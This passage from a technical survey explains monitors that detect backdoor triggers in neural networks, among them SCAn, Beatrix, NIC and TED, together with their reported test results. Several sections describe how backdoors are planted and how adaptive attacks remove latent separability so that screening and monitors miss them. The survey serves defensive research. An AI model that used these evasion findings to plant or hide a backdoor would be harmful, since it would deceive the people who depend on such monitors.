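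On CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. In their main results, one round of removal left at most 57 poisoned images, and usually fewer than ten. After retraining, the trigger worked about as rarely as on a network trained only on clean data. The lengths of the hidden states, by contrast, overlapped considerably between clean and poisoned images.

Researchers still use the method. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models that process program code, and *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses it as one step of a larger defence. In an early test in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), however, it removed no poisoned images for most pairs of classes, although 100 of the 800 images were poisoned and it could remove 135. The hidden states of the poisoned and clean images barely differed.

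Neither method can be used directly at run time, because both need many poisoned examples at once. A monitor with only a trusted set has no second cluster to find, so it can only test whether a new hidden state fits the clean ones.

In *Detecting Backdoors in Neural Networks Using Novel Feature-Based Anomaly Detection*, Fu, Veldanda and colleagues (2020) tested two ways of doing this on eleven backdoored networks. One was an existing detector based on the Mahalanobis distance. On handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and faces, it missed 0% to 18% of triggered images and flagged 8% to 14% of clean ones. It failed on all three traffic sign networks. A lack of clean data is unlikely to be the reason, since the detector had about 5,000 clean images for traffic signs, as many as for CIFAR-10.

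The other was their own monitor, which makes two checks. It compares the size of the hidden state, measured by the L1, L2 and L∞ norms, with its size on clean images. It also passes the hidden state to a small second classifier, trained only on clean images, and raises an alarm if that classifier disagrees with the network. In seven of the eleven networks, the size check alone missed at least 94% of triggered images. In six of those seven, the second classifier caught roughly 90% or more, so the hidden states were normal in size but did not match the class the network had chosen. In the seventh, a traffic sign network whose trigger was a photo filter, the complete monitor still missed 79%.

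### SCAn: separating identity from variation

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) introduced SCAn (Statistical Contamination Analyzer) in *Demon in the Variant* to detect source-specific backdoors. They found that these backdoors produce hidden states much closer to those of the target class than ordinary backdoors do. In traffic sign networks with source-specific backdoors, Activation Clustering wrongly flagged 77.5% of the clean classes when set to catch 95% of the poisoned ones.

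SCAn treats each hidden state as the sum of two parts:

h = μₜ + e

The identity μₜ is the same for every member of class t, and the variation e covers everything else, such as lighting or the angle of a face. SCAn assumes that e has the same Gaussian distribution in every class. The defender can then learn its covariance S from clean images of all classes and use it to examine any one of them:

1. Estimate S from the clean images.
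2. For each class, find the single centre μ that best fits its hidden states.
3. Split the same hidden states into two groups with centres μ₁ and μ₂, adjusting the groups and centres until they stop changing.
4. Measure how much better two centres fit than one:

J = Σ [(h − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ) − (h − μⱼ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μⱼ)]

where μⱼ is the centre of the group to which h belongs. Both terms are squared Mahalanobis distances. SCAn reports a class as poisoned if its J is far above those of the other classes.

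Suppose a class holds 90 clean images and 10 triggered ones, and the two groups lie 5 standard deviations apart. Using the group averages as centres, J is 225. With 99 clean images and one triggered image, J is about 25. Splitting a clean class in two also improves the fit a little by chance, especially when there are many neurons, so a single triggered image can easily go unnoticed.

At run time, SCAn adds each new image's hidden state to those of the predicted class and repeats the split. It raises an alarm if J is abnormally high and the image falls into the group with fewer clean images. Tang and colleagues estimate that SCAn needs about 50 attack images before it reliably detects further ones, so the earlier attacks may succeed, for example in opening a door lock.

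In the original tests, with a threshold that caught 95% of triggered images, SCAn flagged only 0.20% of clean traffic signs and 0.19% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures. For source-specific backdoors, it flagged 0.32% and 0.47%. These tests used 1,000 clean images. In separate tests on whole classes, clean images equal to 0.3% of the data set were enough, and SCAn still worked when up to 17% of the supposedly clean images in each class were poisoned.

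The assumption of shared variation is plausible for faces and traffic signs. It is less plausible for CIFAR-10, whose classes include frogs and trucks, but the results on that data set suggest that the assumption need not hold exactly. In *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) also question the Gaussian assumption. In their normality test, about 60% of the features in a hidden layer did not follow a Gaussian distribution.

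### Beatrix: recording how channels vary together

Ma and colleagues propose Beatrix, a monitor that needs no attack images and does not assume a Gaussian distribution. It monitors a convolutional layer, whose neurons form channels that each respond to one kind of feature and have one activation for every position in the image.

For every pair of channels, Beatrix multiplies their activations position by position and adds up the products. The results form a Gram matrix:

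G = vvᵀ

where v has one row per channel and one column per position. Suppose an image has two positions and the two channels read (3, 0) and (0, 3). Both channels are active, but in different places, so their entry in the matrix is 3 × 0 + 0 × 3 = 0. If both channels read (3, 0), the entry is 9. A monitor that looks only at each channel's average or maximum can't tell the two images apart.

Beatrix also computes higher-order versions, which give more weight to the largest activations:

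Gᵖ = (vᵖ(vᵖ)ᵀ)^(1/p)

Here each activation is raised to the power p before the multiplication, and each entry of the result is then raised to the power 1/p. Ma and colleagues found that values of p from 1 to 4 were enough.

For 512 channels, the four matrices contain 525,312 different entries. Nobody could estimate a covariance matrix for so many numbers from a small trusted set, so Beatrix checks each entry separately. For each class, it finds an entry's median on clean images and its median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from that median. A few odd images hardly affect either figure. The normal range is

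median ± 10 × MAD

An entry scores 0 if it is inside the range, and otherwise scores its distance from the nearer limit, divided by that limit. The image's anomaly score is the average of these scores over all entries. If the entry in the example had a median of 0.5 and a MAD of 0.2, its upper limit would be 2.5, and a value of 9 would score (9 − 2.5)/2.5, or 2.6.

The last step resembles BadActs, which counts neurons outside their clean range, but here the ranges apply to pairs of channels. The Gram matrix can also reveal a trigger that leaves the average hidden state unchanged, because the matrix's expected value depends on the covariance as well as the mean. SCAn, by contrast, tests for a difference in means.

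Ma and colleagues tested both monitors on backdoors with fixed triggers and with input-dependent ones, where a trigger made for one image seldom worked on another. Beatrix had 30 clean images per class. Half of the 4,000 test images contained a trigger, and the table shows the F1 scores.

| Monitor | Fixed trigger, traffic signs | Fixed trigger, CIFAR-10 | Input-dependent trigger, traffic signs | Input-dependent trigger, CIFAR-10 |
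|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAn | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Beatrix | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Beatrix took 35 millionths of a second per image, while SCAn took 13.6 seconds because it had to repeat its split each time. On Refool, the reflection trigger that had resisted the pruning methods of Zheng and colleagues, Beatrix caught 98.5% of triggered traffic signs at a false positive rate of 1%. It was weaker on text. In a BERT model trained to recognise toxic comments, it caught 89.8% of texts with look-alike characters as the trigger and 75.2% of those with a machine-written sentence as the trigger, both at a false positive rate of 5%. Beatrix and SCAn did worse in later tests with triggers that were both source-specific and input-dependent.

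### The in-flight detector: comparing two explanations

In *Test-Time Detection of Backdoor Triggers for Poisoned Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Xiang and colleagues reduce false alarms on unusual but clean inputs by giving the monitor examples of what a triggered input should look like. They call their detector "in-flight" because it works while the network is in use.

The detector starts from the results of a model scan such as Neural Cleanse, which supplies the suspected target class t and an estimate of the trigger.

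1. Add the estimated trigger to clean images of every class except t, and record their hidden states in the second-to-last layer.
2. Record the hidden states of clean images of class t, without the trigger.
3. Fit a probability distribution, a mixture of Gaussians, to the hidden states of each class.
4. When the network assigns a new image to class t, compute how likely its hidden state h is under each distribution, and find the class c* with the highest likelihood:

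c* = the class c that maximises P(h | θ_c)

where θ_c stands for the fitted distribution of class c. If c* is t, the answer stands. If it is another class, the detector raises an alarm and reports c* as the image's probable true class.

In the toy network, the clean pictures of class B had hidden states (0, 1.5, 0) and (0, 1.2, 0), and lighting the corner of the two class A pictures gives (1.6, 0, 1) and (1.4, 0, 1). A rather dark picture of class B might have hidden state (0, 0.8, 0). That is 0.4 from the nearest trusted state, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.3 would raise a false alarm. The nearest triggered state is 1.9 away, so a monitor that instead checks which group is closer would correctly let the picture pass, without needing a threshold.

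On CIFAR-10, with 100 clean images per class, the in-flight detector caught between 94.5% and 99.97% of triggered images in six backdoored networks and flagged no clean images of the target class. It also correctly identified the original class of 63% to 89% of triggered images. The Neural Cleanse filter, with a false positive rate of about 5%, caught between 0% and 99.6% on the same networks. On a small set of celebrity photographs, the in-flight detector caught at least 98.6% of triggered images but had a false positive rate of 14%. That rate amounts to about two wrongly flagged photographs, because the test had at most 15 clean photographs of the target person.

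Li and colleagues considered only networks in which the scan had already found the backdoor and the right target class. The detector therefore can't do better than the scan. Scans have trouble with large triggers, as the original tests of Neural Cleanse showed. Input-dependent triggers are even harder, since there is no single pattern to reconstruct. When Ma and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on 43 traffic sign networks with such triggers, it found the target class in only eight.

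### Latent separability

All of these methods assume latent separability, meaning that triggered and clean inputs lie apart in the space of hidden states even when the network gives them the same answer. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that finding backdoored examples is not a well-defined task without some assumption about the data or the attack.

*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) gives two good reasons to expect the activations of triggered and clean inputs to separate. The first, which also applies to large activations, is that the trigger's signal has to outweigh the rest of the image. The second is that the network can learn the backdoor as a shortcut that has little to do with its main task, so it doesn't need to represent triggered and clean inputs alike. Chen and colleagues add that a triggered stop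 sign still looks mostly like a stop sign, which the network must distinguish from a speed limit sign to classify clean pictures correctly.

Still, the hidden states of triggered and clean inputs don't have to be separate. Training optimizes a network's final answers, and two inputs can receive the same answer whether their hidden states are far apart or close together. There is more reason to expect separation when the trigger's signal has to be stronger. But a source-specific backdoor also uses the content of the image, which makes its hidden states harder to distinguish from clean ones.

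Qi and colleagues tested the assumption on CIFAR-10 with six existing attacks and two adaptive attacks of their own. They applied four methods that screen training data, including SPECTRE, a more robust successor to Spectral Signatures. The table shows the share of poisoned images each method removed.

| Screening method | Six existing attacks | First adaptive attack | Second adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
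| Spectral Signatures | 54–98% | 13% | 10% |
| Activation Clustering | 0–100% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn | 0–100% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 96–100% | 7% | 0% |

The results for the existing attacks mostly support the assumption. Activation Clustering removed nothing in two of the six cases, but SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poisoned images in the same cases, so the groups were separable even though Activation Clustering failed to separate them. Even SPECTRE found almost none of the poisoned images from the adaptive attacks. Without a defence, these attacks succeeded on 76.5% and 97.5% of triggered images, and after screening and retraining they still succeeded on at least 62% and 93%. Latent separability is therefore common in backdoors whose makers did not try to avoid it, but an attacker who controls only part of the training data can largely remove it.

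These tests do not measure how well a run-time monitor would have done. A monitor can compare inputs with a trusted set, and it can detect triggered inputs that form no cluster, as long as they lie outside the clean region. Qi and colleagues also found that some difference between clean and poisoned images remained under their adaptive attacks when they drew the best boundary using labels that showed which images were poisoned. A defender does not have those labels, and Qi and colleagues note that attackers who control the whole training process have already made the two groups indistinguishable.

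## Unusual flow from one layer to the next

A triggered picture of a truck may produce a hidden state typical of trucks at one layer and one typical of horses at the next. Each state is normal for some clean input, so a monitor that checks the layers separately can miss the trigger. Monitors of layer flow instead test whether a layer's activations are normal given those of the previous layer.

Suppose a monitor summarises two consecutive layers by the class that each hidden state most resembles, and 1,000 clean inputs give these counts:

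| | Next layer: truck | Next layer: horse |
|---|---|---|
| This layer: truck | 498 | 2 |
| This layer: horse | 3 | 497 |

"Horse" is a common result at the next layer, but not among inputs that resembled trucks one layer earlier:

P(next = horse) = 499/1,000 = 49.9%  
P(next = horse | this = truck) = 2/500 = 0.4%

If the monitor flags any change of class, it raises five false alarms per 1,000 clean inputs.

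A trained network's weights are fixed, so in a simple layered network the full hidden state of one layer determines the next layer exactly, for clean and triggered inputs alike. No transition is abnormal in itself. It can look unusual only to a monitor that uses a summary of each layer or an approximate model of the transitions learned from clean inputs. When such a monitor raises an alarm, the input's hidden state differed from clean ones in a way that the next layer made easier to detect.

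### Adversarial examples and triggered inputs

Much of the evidence on flow between layers comes from adversarial examples. An adversarial example exploits a weakness that ordinary training left in the network by accident, and the attacker usually computes a small change for each picture. A triggered input instead exploits behaviour that someone planted, and one trigger often works on many pictures. Adversarial patches fall in between, because they are conspicuous patterns that work on many pictures, like a trigger, but fool a network that nobody has tampered with.

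Adversarial examples and backdoors both have to change the network's answer, and a monitor that learns only from clean inputs can be built without knowing which attack it will face, so there is reason to expect some results on adversarial examples to carry over to backdoors. The main difference is that someone making an adversarial example can change only the input, while a backdoor attacker who knows about the monitor may also be able to train the network so that triggered inputs produce normal-looking hidden states. A monitor that detects adversarial examples designed to evade it could therefore still miss a backdoor designed to do the same.

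### NIC: checking values and transitions

*NIC* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2019) adapts an idea from software security. Programmers can detect some attacks by checking invariants, which are conditions that hold whenever a program runs normally. For example, only certain lines of code might ever call a particular function. NIC learns two kinds of invariant for a neural network. Value invariants describe the normal activations within each layer. Provenance invariants describe how the active neurons in one layer lead to those in the next.

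The defender builds and uses them as follows:

1. For each layer, train a one-class support vector machine on the activations that clean inputs produce. This model draws a boundary around the clean data and estimates the probability that a new input belongs inside. It serves as the layer's value invariant.
2. For each layer l, cut the network off after that layer and attach a new output layer with the original classes. Train only the new output layer. The result is a list of class probabilities, Dₗ(x), based on the features available at layer l.
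3. For each pair of consecutive layers, join the lists Dₗ(x) and Dₗ₊₁(x) and train another one-class model on the joined lists. This is the provenance invariant.
4. For each new input, compute the probabilities from all these models and pass them to a final one-class model, which makes the joint decision.

The second step provides the summary. One of the networks had a layer with 802,816 neurons, so a direct model of two layers of that size would have to describe about 1.6 million activations. For a network with ten classes, the joined list has only 20 numbers.

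One example of a violation comes from a face recognition network with 2,622 possible identities, which was backdoored to identify anyone pictured with the trigger as the actor A.J. Buckley. For clean photographs of another actor, Mark Pellegrino, layers 17 and 18 typically gave him probabilities of 0.89 and 0.90. When a photograph of Pellegrino contained the trigger, layer 17 still gave him 0.87, but layer 18 gave Buckley 0.93.

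NIC was designed mainly to detect adversarial examples, but the 11 attacks used to test it included one backdoor method, the same Trojan Attack used to test the Neural Cleanse filter. The table shows the share of triggered images caught, with the false positive rate in brackets.

| Network | Value invariants alone | Provenance invariants alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, first network | 76% (3.2%) | 100% (0.5%) | 100% (3.7%) |
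| Handwritten digits, second network | 72% (2.1%) | 100% (0.4%) | 100% (2.5%) |
| Faces | 46% (2.2%) | 100% (0.2%) | 100% (2.4%) |

For these backdoors, the value invariants added false alarms but no detections. NIC includes them because some adversarial examples change every pixel slightly, and these examples show up more clearly in the activations of the first few layers than in the transitions between layers.

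The perfect scores come from 100 triggered images per network, so the true rates could be about three percentage points lower. A bigger limitation is that all three backdoors came from Trojan Attack, which retrains only part of the network. Ma, Liu and colleagues explain that triggered images behave much like clean ones up to the altered layer and then change abruptly, and a provenance invariant detects that change. Ordinary data poisoning can adjust every layer, so the change might be more gradual. NIC also learned from 60% of each data set, far more clean data than most trusted sets contain.

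The choice of one-class model also made a large difference. On one of the digit networks, NIC detected only 26% of triggered images when a nearest-neighbour method replaced the support vector machine, and 32% when the support vector machine was limited to straight boundaries.

Across all the networks, NIC's false positive rate was between 2.4% and 4.2% on digits, faces and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a large collection of varied photographs, it ranged from 7.2% to 15.9%, and the highest rate was slightly above the 15% limit given in the paper's introduction. None of the backdoor tests used ImageNet, so there is no evidence that NIC detects triggers in such varied pictures.

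Ma, Liu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew everything about the network and the detector, using adversarial examples rather than triggers. To make the detector harder to predict, they trained three versions on randomly altered activations and took a majority vote. The attack always failed when its settings stayed within the range used in earlier research. Without that limit, it succeeded 97% of the time on digits and CIFAR-10, but computing time rose from about one second to 20 minutes per image. Many of the images made to fool even a single detector were also no longer recognisable. The extra time is an obstacle for an attacker who must repeat the work for every image, but it would matter much less to a backdoor attacker, who can do the work once, during training.

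### Predicting the next layer

*TMT* (2026) tests layer flow on backdoors in robot control. The networks are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A small second network learns, from runs without a trigger, to predict how the hidden state changes between adjacent layers:

Δₗ = (hₗ₊₁ − hₗ) / σₗ

Here σₗ is the typical size of the change at layer l. At run time, the monitor compares the predicted change with the real one and averages the squared error over the tokens with the largest errors. It also checks whether the tokens entering the main network look normal, and either check can raise the alarm.

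The monitor was trained on three tasks from a simulated set and tested on the rest. The table shows the share of runs with at least one alarm.

| Trigger and planted behaviour | Triggered runs flagged | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A white patch makes the robot fail its task | 100% | 0.57% |
| A physical box redirects the robot to another goal | 83.4% | 8.57% |
| The word "carefully" and a red dot make it open its gripper | 73.6% | 0% |

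For the box and gripper attacks, the token check had better coverage than the transition check on the three familiar tasks but worse coverage on the new ones. The transition check's advantage on new tasks is encouraging because unfamiliar clean inputs often cause false alarms. A plausible explanation is that a new task changes the hidden states a lot, but the same weights still carry them from one layer to the next.

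The monitor chooses which transition to watch only after it has flagged and confirmed a triggered run on a familiar task, so the results for the transition check assume an earlier attack. *TMT* did best or tied for best against ten other detectors, but it describes this comparison as post hoc, which makes the ranking weaker evidence than one from a comparison planned in advance.

Backdoors in a model's architecture can disrupt the flow between layers more directly. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) describes added code that inserts a fixed vector into an intermediate hidden state whenever the trigger appears. Because the normal layers did not produce this change, the usual relation between neighbouring layers can no longer hold at all.

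The monitor in that work measures the cosine similarity between consecutive hidden states:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose a two-neuron hidden state is (1, 0) at one layer and (0.9, 0.2) at the next, which gives a similarity of 0.98. If the backdoor adds (0, 2) to the second state, it becomes (0.9, 2.2) and the similarity falls to 0.38. The monitor computes the similarity for every pair of consecutive layers and passes the results to an isolation forest, which scores points by how easily random splits separate them from the rest of the data. It trains the forest only on clean inputs.

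On Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, the monitor flagged all 500 triggered prompts and 2.6% of clean ones. On BLIP, used here to retrieve images that match a text, it flagged 92.4% of triggered prompts and 9.93% of clean ones. The alarms could also help identify the trigger. For Qwen3-VL, the trigger word influenced the anomaly score most in 499 of the 500 prompts, and deleting the most influential word cancelled the alarm in 491.

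Reading the code was much less effective. Fourteen machine learning practitioners reviewed the relevant files, and none noticed the backdoors at first. After they were warned that there might be a backdoor, only one reviewer found it, and in only one of the two models. But the researchers had built both the backdoor and the monitor, and a large vector inserted at one point is close to the ideal target for a similarity check.

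### Active paths: reading off each feature's contribution

The flow between layers can also show which part of an input caused an answer. In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths with Application to Intrusion Detection*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) use the fact that each neuron in a ReLU network is either off (zero) or on (equal to its pre-activation). Once it is known which neurons are on for a given input, the rest of the calculation is only multiplication by fixed weights and addition.

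In a network with one hidden layer, let xⱼ be the input features, wₖⱼ the weight from feature j to neuron k, and vₖ the weight from neuron k to the output score s. Let mₖ be 1 if neuron k is on and 0 if it is off. Then

zₖ = bₖ + Σⱼ wₖⱼ xⱼ  
s = c + Σₖ vₖ mₖ zₖ

where bₖ and c are constants. Substituting the first line into the second gives

s = C + Σⱼ βⱼ xⱼ, with βⱼ = Σₖ vₖ mₖ wₖⱼ

where C collects all the constant terms. For this particular input, the score is a linear function of the features. Each term in βⱼ belongs to one path from feature j through neuron k to the output, and the term vanishes if the neuron is off. The paths that remain are the active paths. With more layers, the same argument applies to the product of all the weights along each path. The contribution of feature j is its slope times its value:

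φⱼ = βⱼ xⱼ

Take an intrusion detector with two features and two hidden neurons that reports an attack if s is above zero:

z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂  
z₂ = 5x₂ − 4  
s = h₁ − 4h₂

For the malicious input (0.8, 0.5), the pre-activations are 2.1 and −1.5. Only the first neuron is on, so the slopes are 2 and 1, and the contributions are 1.6 and 0.5. They add up to a score of 2.1, and the detector correctly reports an attack.

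When the trigger raises the second feature to 1, the pre-activations become 2.6 and 1, and both neurons are on. The first feature's slope is still 2, but the second's becomes 1 − 4 × 5 = −19. The second feature's contribution therefore falls from 0.5 to −19, although its value only doubled. The constant is now 16, so the score is 1.6 − 19 + 16 = −1.4, and the detector misses the attack. The contribution overstates the trigger's net effect because it leaves out the constant, but it clearly shows which feature is responsible.

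Høyheim and colleagues look for such jumps in a collection of data:

1. Compute every feature's contribution for every example.
2. Compress the contributions to fewer dimensions and cluster them.
3. Compare each cluster's average contributions with those of the largest cluster, and have a person inspect the features that differ most.

They tested the method on about 1.9 million records of network traffic from simulated attacks on a small enterprise. The classifier had 121 input features and three hidden layers. The trigger used a packet's time-to-live, a counter that limits how far the packet can travel through a network. The highest value in a clean record was between 62 and 64, and the trigger set it to 66. With triggers in 1% of the data, the classifier recognised 91.3% of malicious traffic without the trigger and 5.2% with it.

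Among the records classified as benign, the smaller cluster contained 3,233 records, all with the trigger. Only three triggered records were in the main cluster. A second backdoor, which also set the lowest time-to-live value to 61, was harder to isolate. The smaller cluster contained 3,143 records, again all triggered, but another 430 triggered records were in the main cluster. Clustering therefore separated about 88% of the triggered records.

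The researchers then removed the weights on the paths that the trigger features used most to reach the first hidden layer. Without retraining, the network again recognised 90.9% of malicious traffic containing the first trigger and 90.5% containing the second. Its accuracy on clean traffic hardly changed.

This method finds the trigger by clustering data that already contain it. The defender can build a run-time filter only afterwards, once they know which contributions to watch for. The experiments measured the clustering and the repair but did not test such a filter. Both triggers used numbers outside the normal range of the traffic, so a simple range check on the input would have caught them without using the network's internal values. Active paths would be more useful for a trigger made of individually normal values, which the experiments did not include.

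Høyheim and colleagues say that when contributions are high, their method cannot distinguish a backdoor from strong overfitting or a genuine correlation in the data, so somebody who knows the field has to judge.

### Graphs of the whole calculation

Other methods record the active neurons and connections as a graph and compare the graphs of different inputs. An early version, *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction* (Qiu, Leng and colleagues, 2019), starts at the predicted class and works backwards. For each important neuron, it keeps the smallest set of incoming connections that together supply at least half of the neuron's value. The result is the input's effective path. The class path combines the effective paths of all correctly classified training images in a class.

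The similarity score is the share of the input's connections that also belong to the path of the predicted class:

similarity = |S ∩ S_class| / |S|

where S is the set of connections in the input's path. If a picture classified as a horse uses 200 connections and 190 of them belong to the horse path, it scores 0.95. A picture that reaches the same answer with only 120 of them scores 0.6.

The tests used adversarial examples, not backdoors. The AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.95 on handwritten digits and between 0.82 and 0.89 on ImageNet. For adversarial patches, the attack most like a visible trigger, it was between 0.80 and 0.90, and the largest patches were the easiest to detect. The detector needed some adversarial examples to learn how much weight to give each layer.

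*DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) records more of the calculation in inference provenance graphs, which resemble the audit logs that security teams use to trace which program opened which file. Each active neuron is a node labelled with its activation, and the weights are the connections. DeepProv uses these graphs mainly to repair networks, by finding neurons that behave differently on clean and adversarial inputs and moving their activations towards clean values. Correcting a single layer raised accuracy under attack by about 55% on average.

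In *NeuroTrace*, Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues (2026) train a detector on these graphs, labelled as coming from clean or adversarial inputs. The detector is a graph neural network, which takes a graph as its input. Trained on 800 graphs of each kind from CIFAR-10, it was 96.8% to 99% accurate against six attacks. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 89% to 99% of adversarial examples. Accuracy stayed above 96% when the detector was trained on attacks that use the attacked network's internal details and tested on attacks that do not, or the reverse.

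Neither DeepProv nor NeuroTrace was tested on backdoors. NeuroTrace's results may not carry over, because its detector learned from examples of attacks and a defender rarely has examples of an unknown trigger. Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues also did not test the detector against attackers who try to avoid it. The method can also be slow. Building one graph for a CIFAR-10 picture took 16 to 21 seconds from start to finish, although the paper also reports 15 to 25 milliseconds per picture for extraction in batches. The researchers recommend the method for offline audits and investigations for now.

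### Shortcuts from early layers to late ones

*Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a study of whole models, gives some independent support to the idea that backdoors change the flow between layers. The researchers trained 70 clean and 70 backdoored networks to read handwritten digits. They ran the same mixture of clean and triggered images through all 140 and measured how strongly each pair of neurons rose and fell together, whether or not they were directly connected.

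They turned each correlation ρ into a distance, 1 − ρ, and linked every pair of neurons whose distance was below a limit, which they gradually raised. As the limit rises, separate groups of neurons merge, and closed loops appear and later fill in. Persistent homology, a mathematical method, tracks how long each group and loop lasts.

In the backdoored networks, groups merged earlier and some loops lasted much longer. The longest-lasting loop contained a strong link between an early layer and a late one, which clean networks hardly ever had. Such a link makes sense for a small, simple trigger, because early layers can recognise the trigger and the final answer depends heavily on it, so neurons far apart in the network become active together.

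This finding can't be used directly to monitor a network at run time, because a correlation can only be measured across many inputs. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues instead used the pattern to scan finished models, with a classifier trained on other models known to be clean or backdoored. The method needed only a few clean images, which it altered pixel by pixel to get enough variation. Its AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 1.00 on five collections of models that the researchers had trained themselves. On models from a public competition, it was 0.87 for one type of network and 0.69 for another.

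A monitor that compares only neighbouring layers can also miss an unusual link between distant ones. Suppose ten consecutive layers each shift the class probabilities a tenth of the way from truck to horse. Each step might be within the normal range, even if clean inputs almost never make the complete change. To detect that change, a monitor has to consider all the layers together, for example by ranking how close the input is at each layer to clean inputs of the class the network finally chooses.

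## The path of an input across all layers

Topological Evolution Dynamics (TED) checks at each layer how close an input is to trusted inputs from the class that the network finally chooses. If the network classifies a picture of a truck as a horse, the picture starts out far from the trusted pictures of horses, so a slow drift toward them shows up as clearly as a sudden jump.

Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) observe in *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics* that a truck with a trigger still has the shapes and textures of a truck, even when the backdoor makes the network classify it as a horse. The early layers should therefore place it near other trucks, and only later layers should place it near horses.

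### Ranking the trusted inputs

TED works as follows:

1. Run m trusted inputs from each of the c classes through the network, and store their hidden states at N layers.
2. For a new input, note the class that the network predicts.
3. At each layer l, sort all the trusted inputs by the distance between their hidden states and that of the new input.
4. Record the rank Kₗ, which is the position in this order of the first trusted input from the predicted class. If the closest trusted input belongs to that class, Kₗ is 1.
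5. Pass the list of ranks (K₁, K₂, …, K_N) to an outlier detector that has learned from the lists of the trusted inputs.

Suppose a network has five layers and ten classes, and the trusted set holds 20 pictures per class. The network classifies two new pictures as horses, with these ranks:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean picture of a horse | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
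| Picture of a truck with a trigger | 41 | 37 | 22 | 3 | 1 |

At layer 1, 40 trusted pictures are closer to the truck than the nearest horse is, possibly all 20 trucks and all 20 cars. That number falls to 21 at layer 3, and at layer 5 the closest trusted picture is a horse. A monitor that used only layer 5 would not distinguish the two pictures.

Mo, Zhang and colleagues use ranks because distances can't be compared across layers. A distance of 5 may be large in a layer with 100 neurons and tiny in one with 100,000, but a rank of 1 means the predicted class is closest in any layer.

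High ranks are not always suspicious, though. If a layer carried no information about the class, the order of the trusted inputs would be random, and the average rank would be

(cm + 1) / (m + 1) = 201 / 21 = 9.6

A clean picture could therefore easily have a rank of 10 in an early layer that responds mainly to colour and texture, so the outlier detector has to learn how much variation is normal at each layer. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the trusted lists vary most, and gives more weight to deviations along directions where they hardly vary. If clean pictures often have high ranks at layer 1 but almost never at layer 3, the truck's rank of 22 at layer 3 can count for more than its 41 at layer 1.

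By default, 5% of the trusted inputs exceed the threshold, so an operator can expect to flag about 5% of clean inputs even if the network has no backdoor. With a stricter threshold, four standard deviations above the mean score, TED still detected 92.4% of triggered images in one CIFAR-10 network and flagged only 0.7% of images in a network without a backdoor.

### A backdoor that is both source-specific and input-dependent

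SCAn, which splits a class into two groups, was built for source-specific backdoors, and Beatrix, which records how channels vary together, was built for input-dependent triggers. Mo, Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on a source-specific backdoor whose triggers are input-dependent, so a trigger made for one picture fails on others. The backdoor succeeded on at least 98.4% of pictures from its one source class and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point.

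The test also included two older monitors. STRIP blends the input with other pictures and checks whether the network keeps giving the same answer. SentiNet looks for a small region of the picture that determines the answer. The researchers set every monitor to flag about 5% of clean pictures.

| Monitor | Triggered images caught: digits | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Harmless images with a trigger flagged: digits | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
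|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TED | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.3% | 4.0% | 0.9% |
| Beatrix | 82.5% | 90.0% | 100% | 4.3% | 46.7% | 62.6% |
| SCAn | 44.0% | 36.5% | 99.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| STRIP | 0.5% | 0% | 0.5% | 4.0% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| SentiNet | 2.8% | 6.8% | 5.3% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The last three columns cover pictures that carry a trigger but come from other classes, so the network still classifies them correctly. Beatrix flagged 47% of these on CIFAR-10 and 63% on traffic signs, because the trigger changes how channels vary together whether or not it activates the backdoor. TED compares each picture with its predicted class, which is correct here, so the ranks stay low.

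Mo, Zhang and colleagues count Beatrix's alarms on these pictures as errors, but an operator might welcome them as a warning that somebody is probing the system, since ordinary pictures do not contain such triggers. Beatrix raised false alarms on at most 4.6% of pictures without a trigger. It also caught every attack on traffic signs, where it might have been as useful as TED in practice. TED has a clearer advantage on digits, where Beatrix missed 17.5% of attacks, and on CIFAR-10, where it missed 10%.

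On backdoors that were only input-dependent or only source-specific, the specialised monitors did about as well as TED or better. For an input-dependent trigger that works on every class, Beatrix caught 99.0% of triggered images on CIFAR-10 and TED caught 91.6%, though TED raised fewer false alarms. For a source-specific backdoor with a fixed trigger, both TED and SCAn could catch 95% of triggered images on CIFAR-10 with a false positive rate below 1%, but TED, unlike SCAn, can check the very first attack.

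TED also worked on larger pictures, with an AUROC of 0.93 on the faces of 83 public figures and 0.997 on 100 classes from ImageNet. These tests used 200 trusted pictures per class, or 20,000 for ImageNet, which would be hard to collect for someone who only bought the network. In a smaller test, however, a detector fitted to ten ImageNet classes caught 93.5% of triggered pictures from ten other classes, with 3.5% false positives, so at least some of what it learns about normal paths carries over between classes.

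The choice of layers matters most in small networks. In a four-layer network with another source-specific backdoor, TED's AUROC was 0.74 when TED used only the convolutional layers and 0.98 when it also used the ReLU outputs and the final layers. In a deeper network, the same change raised the AUROC from 0.95 to 0.99.

### Attackers who know about TED

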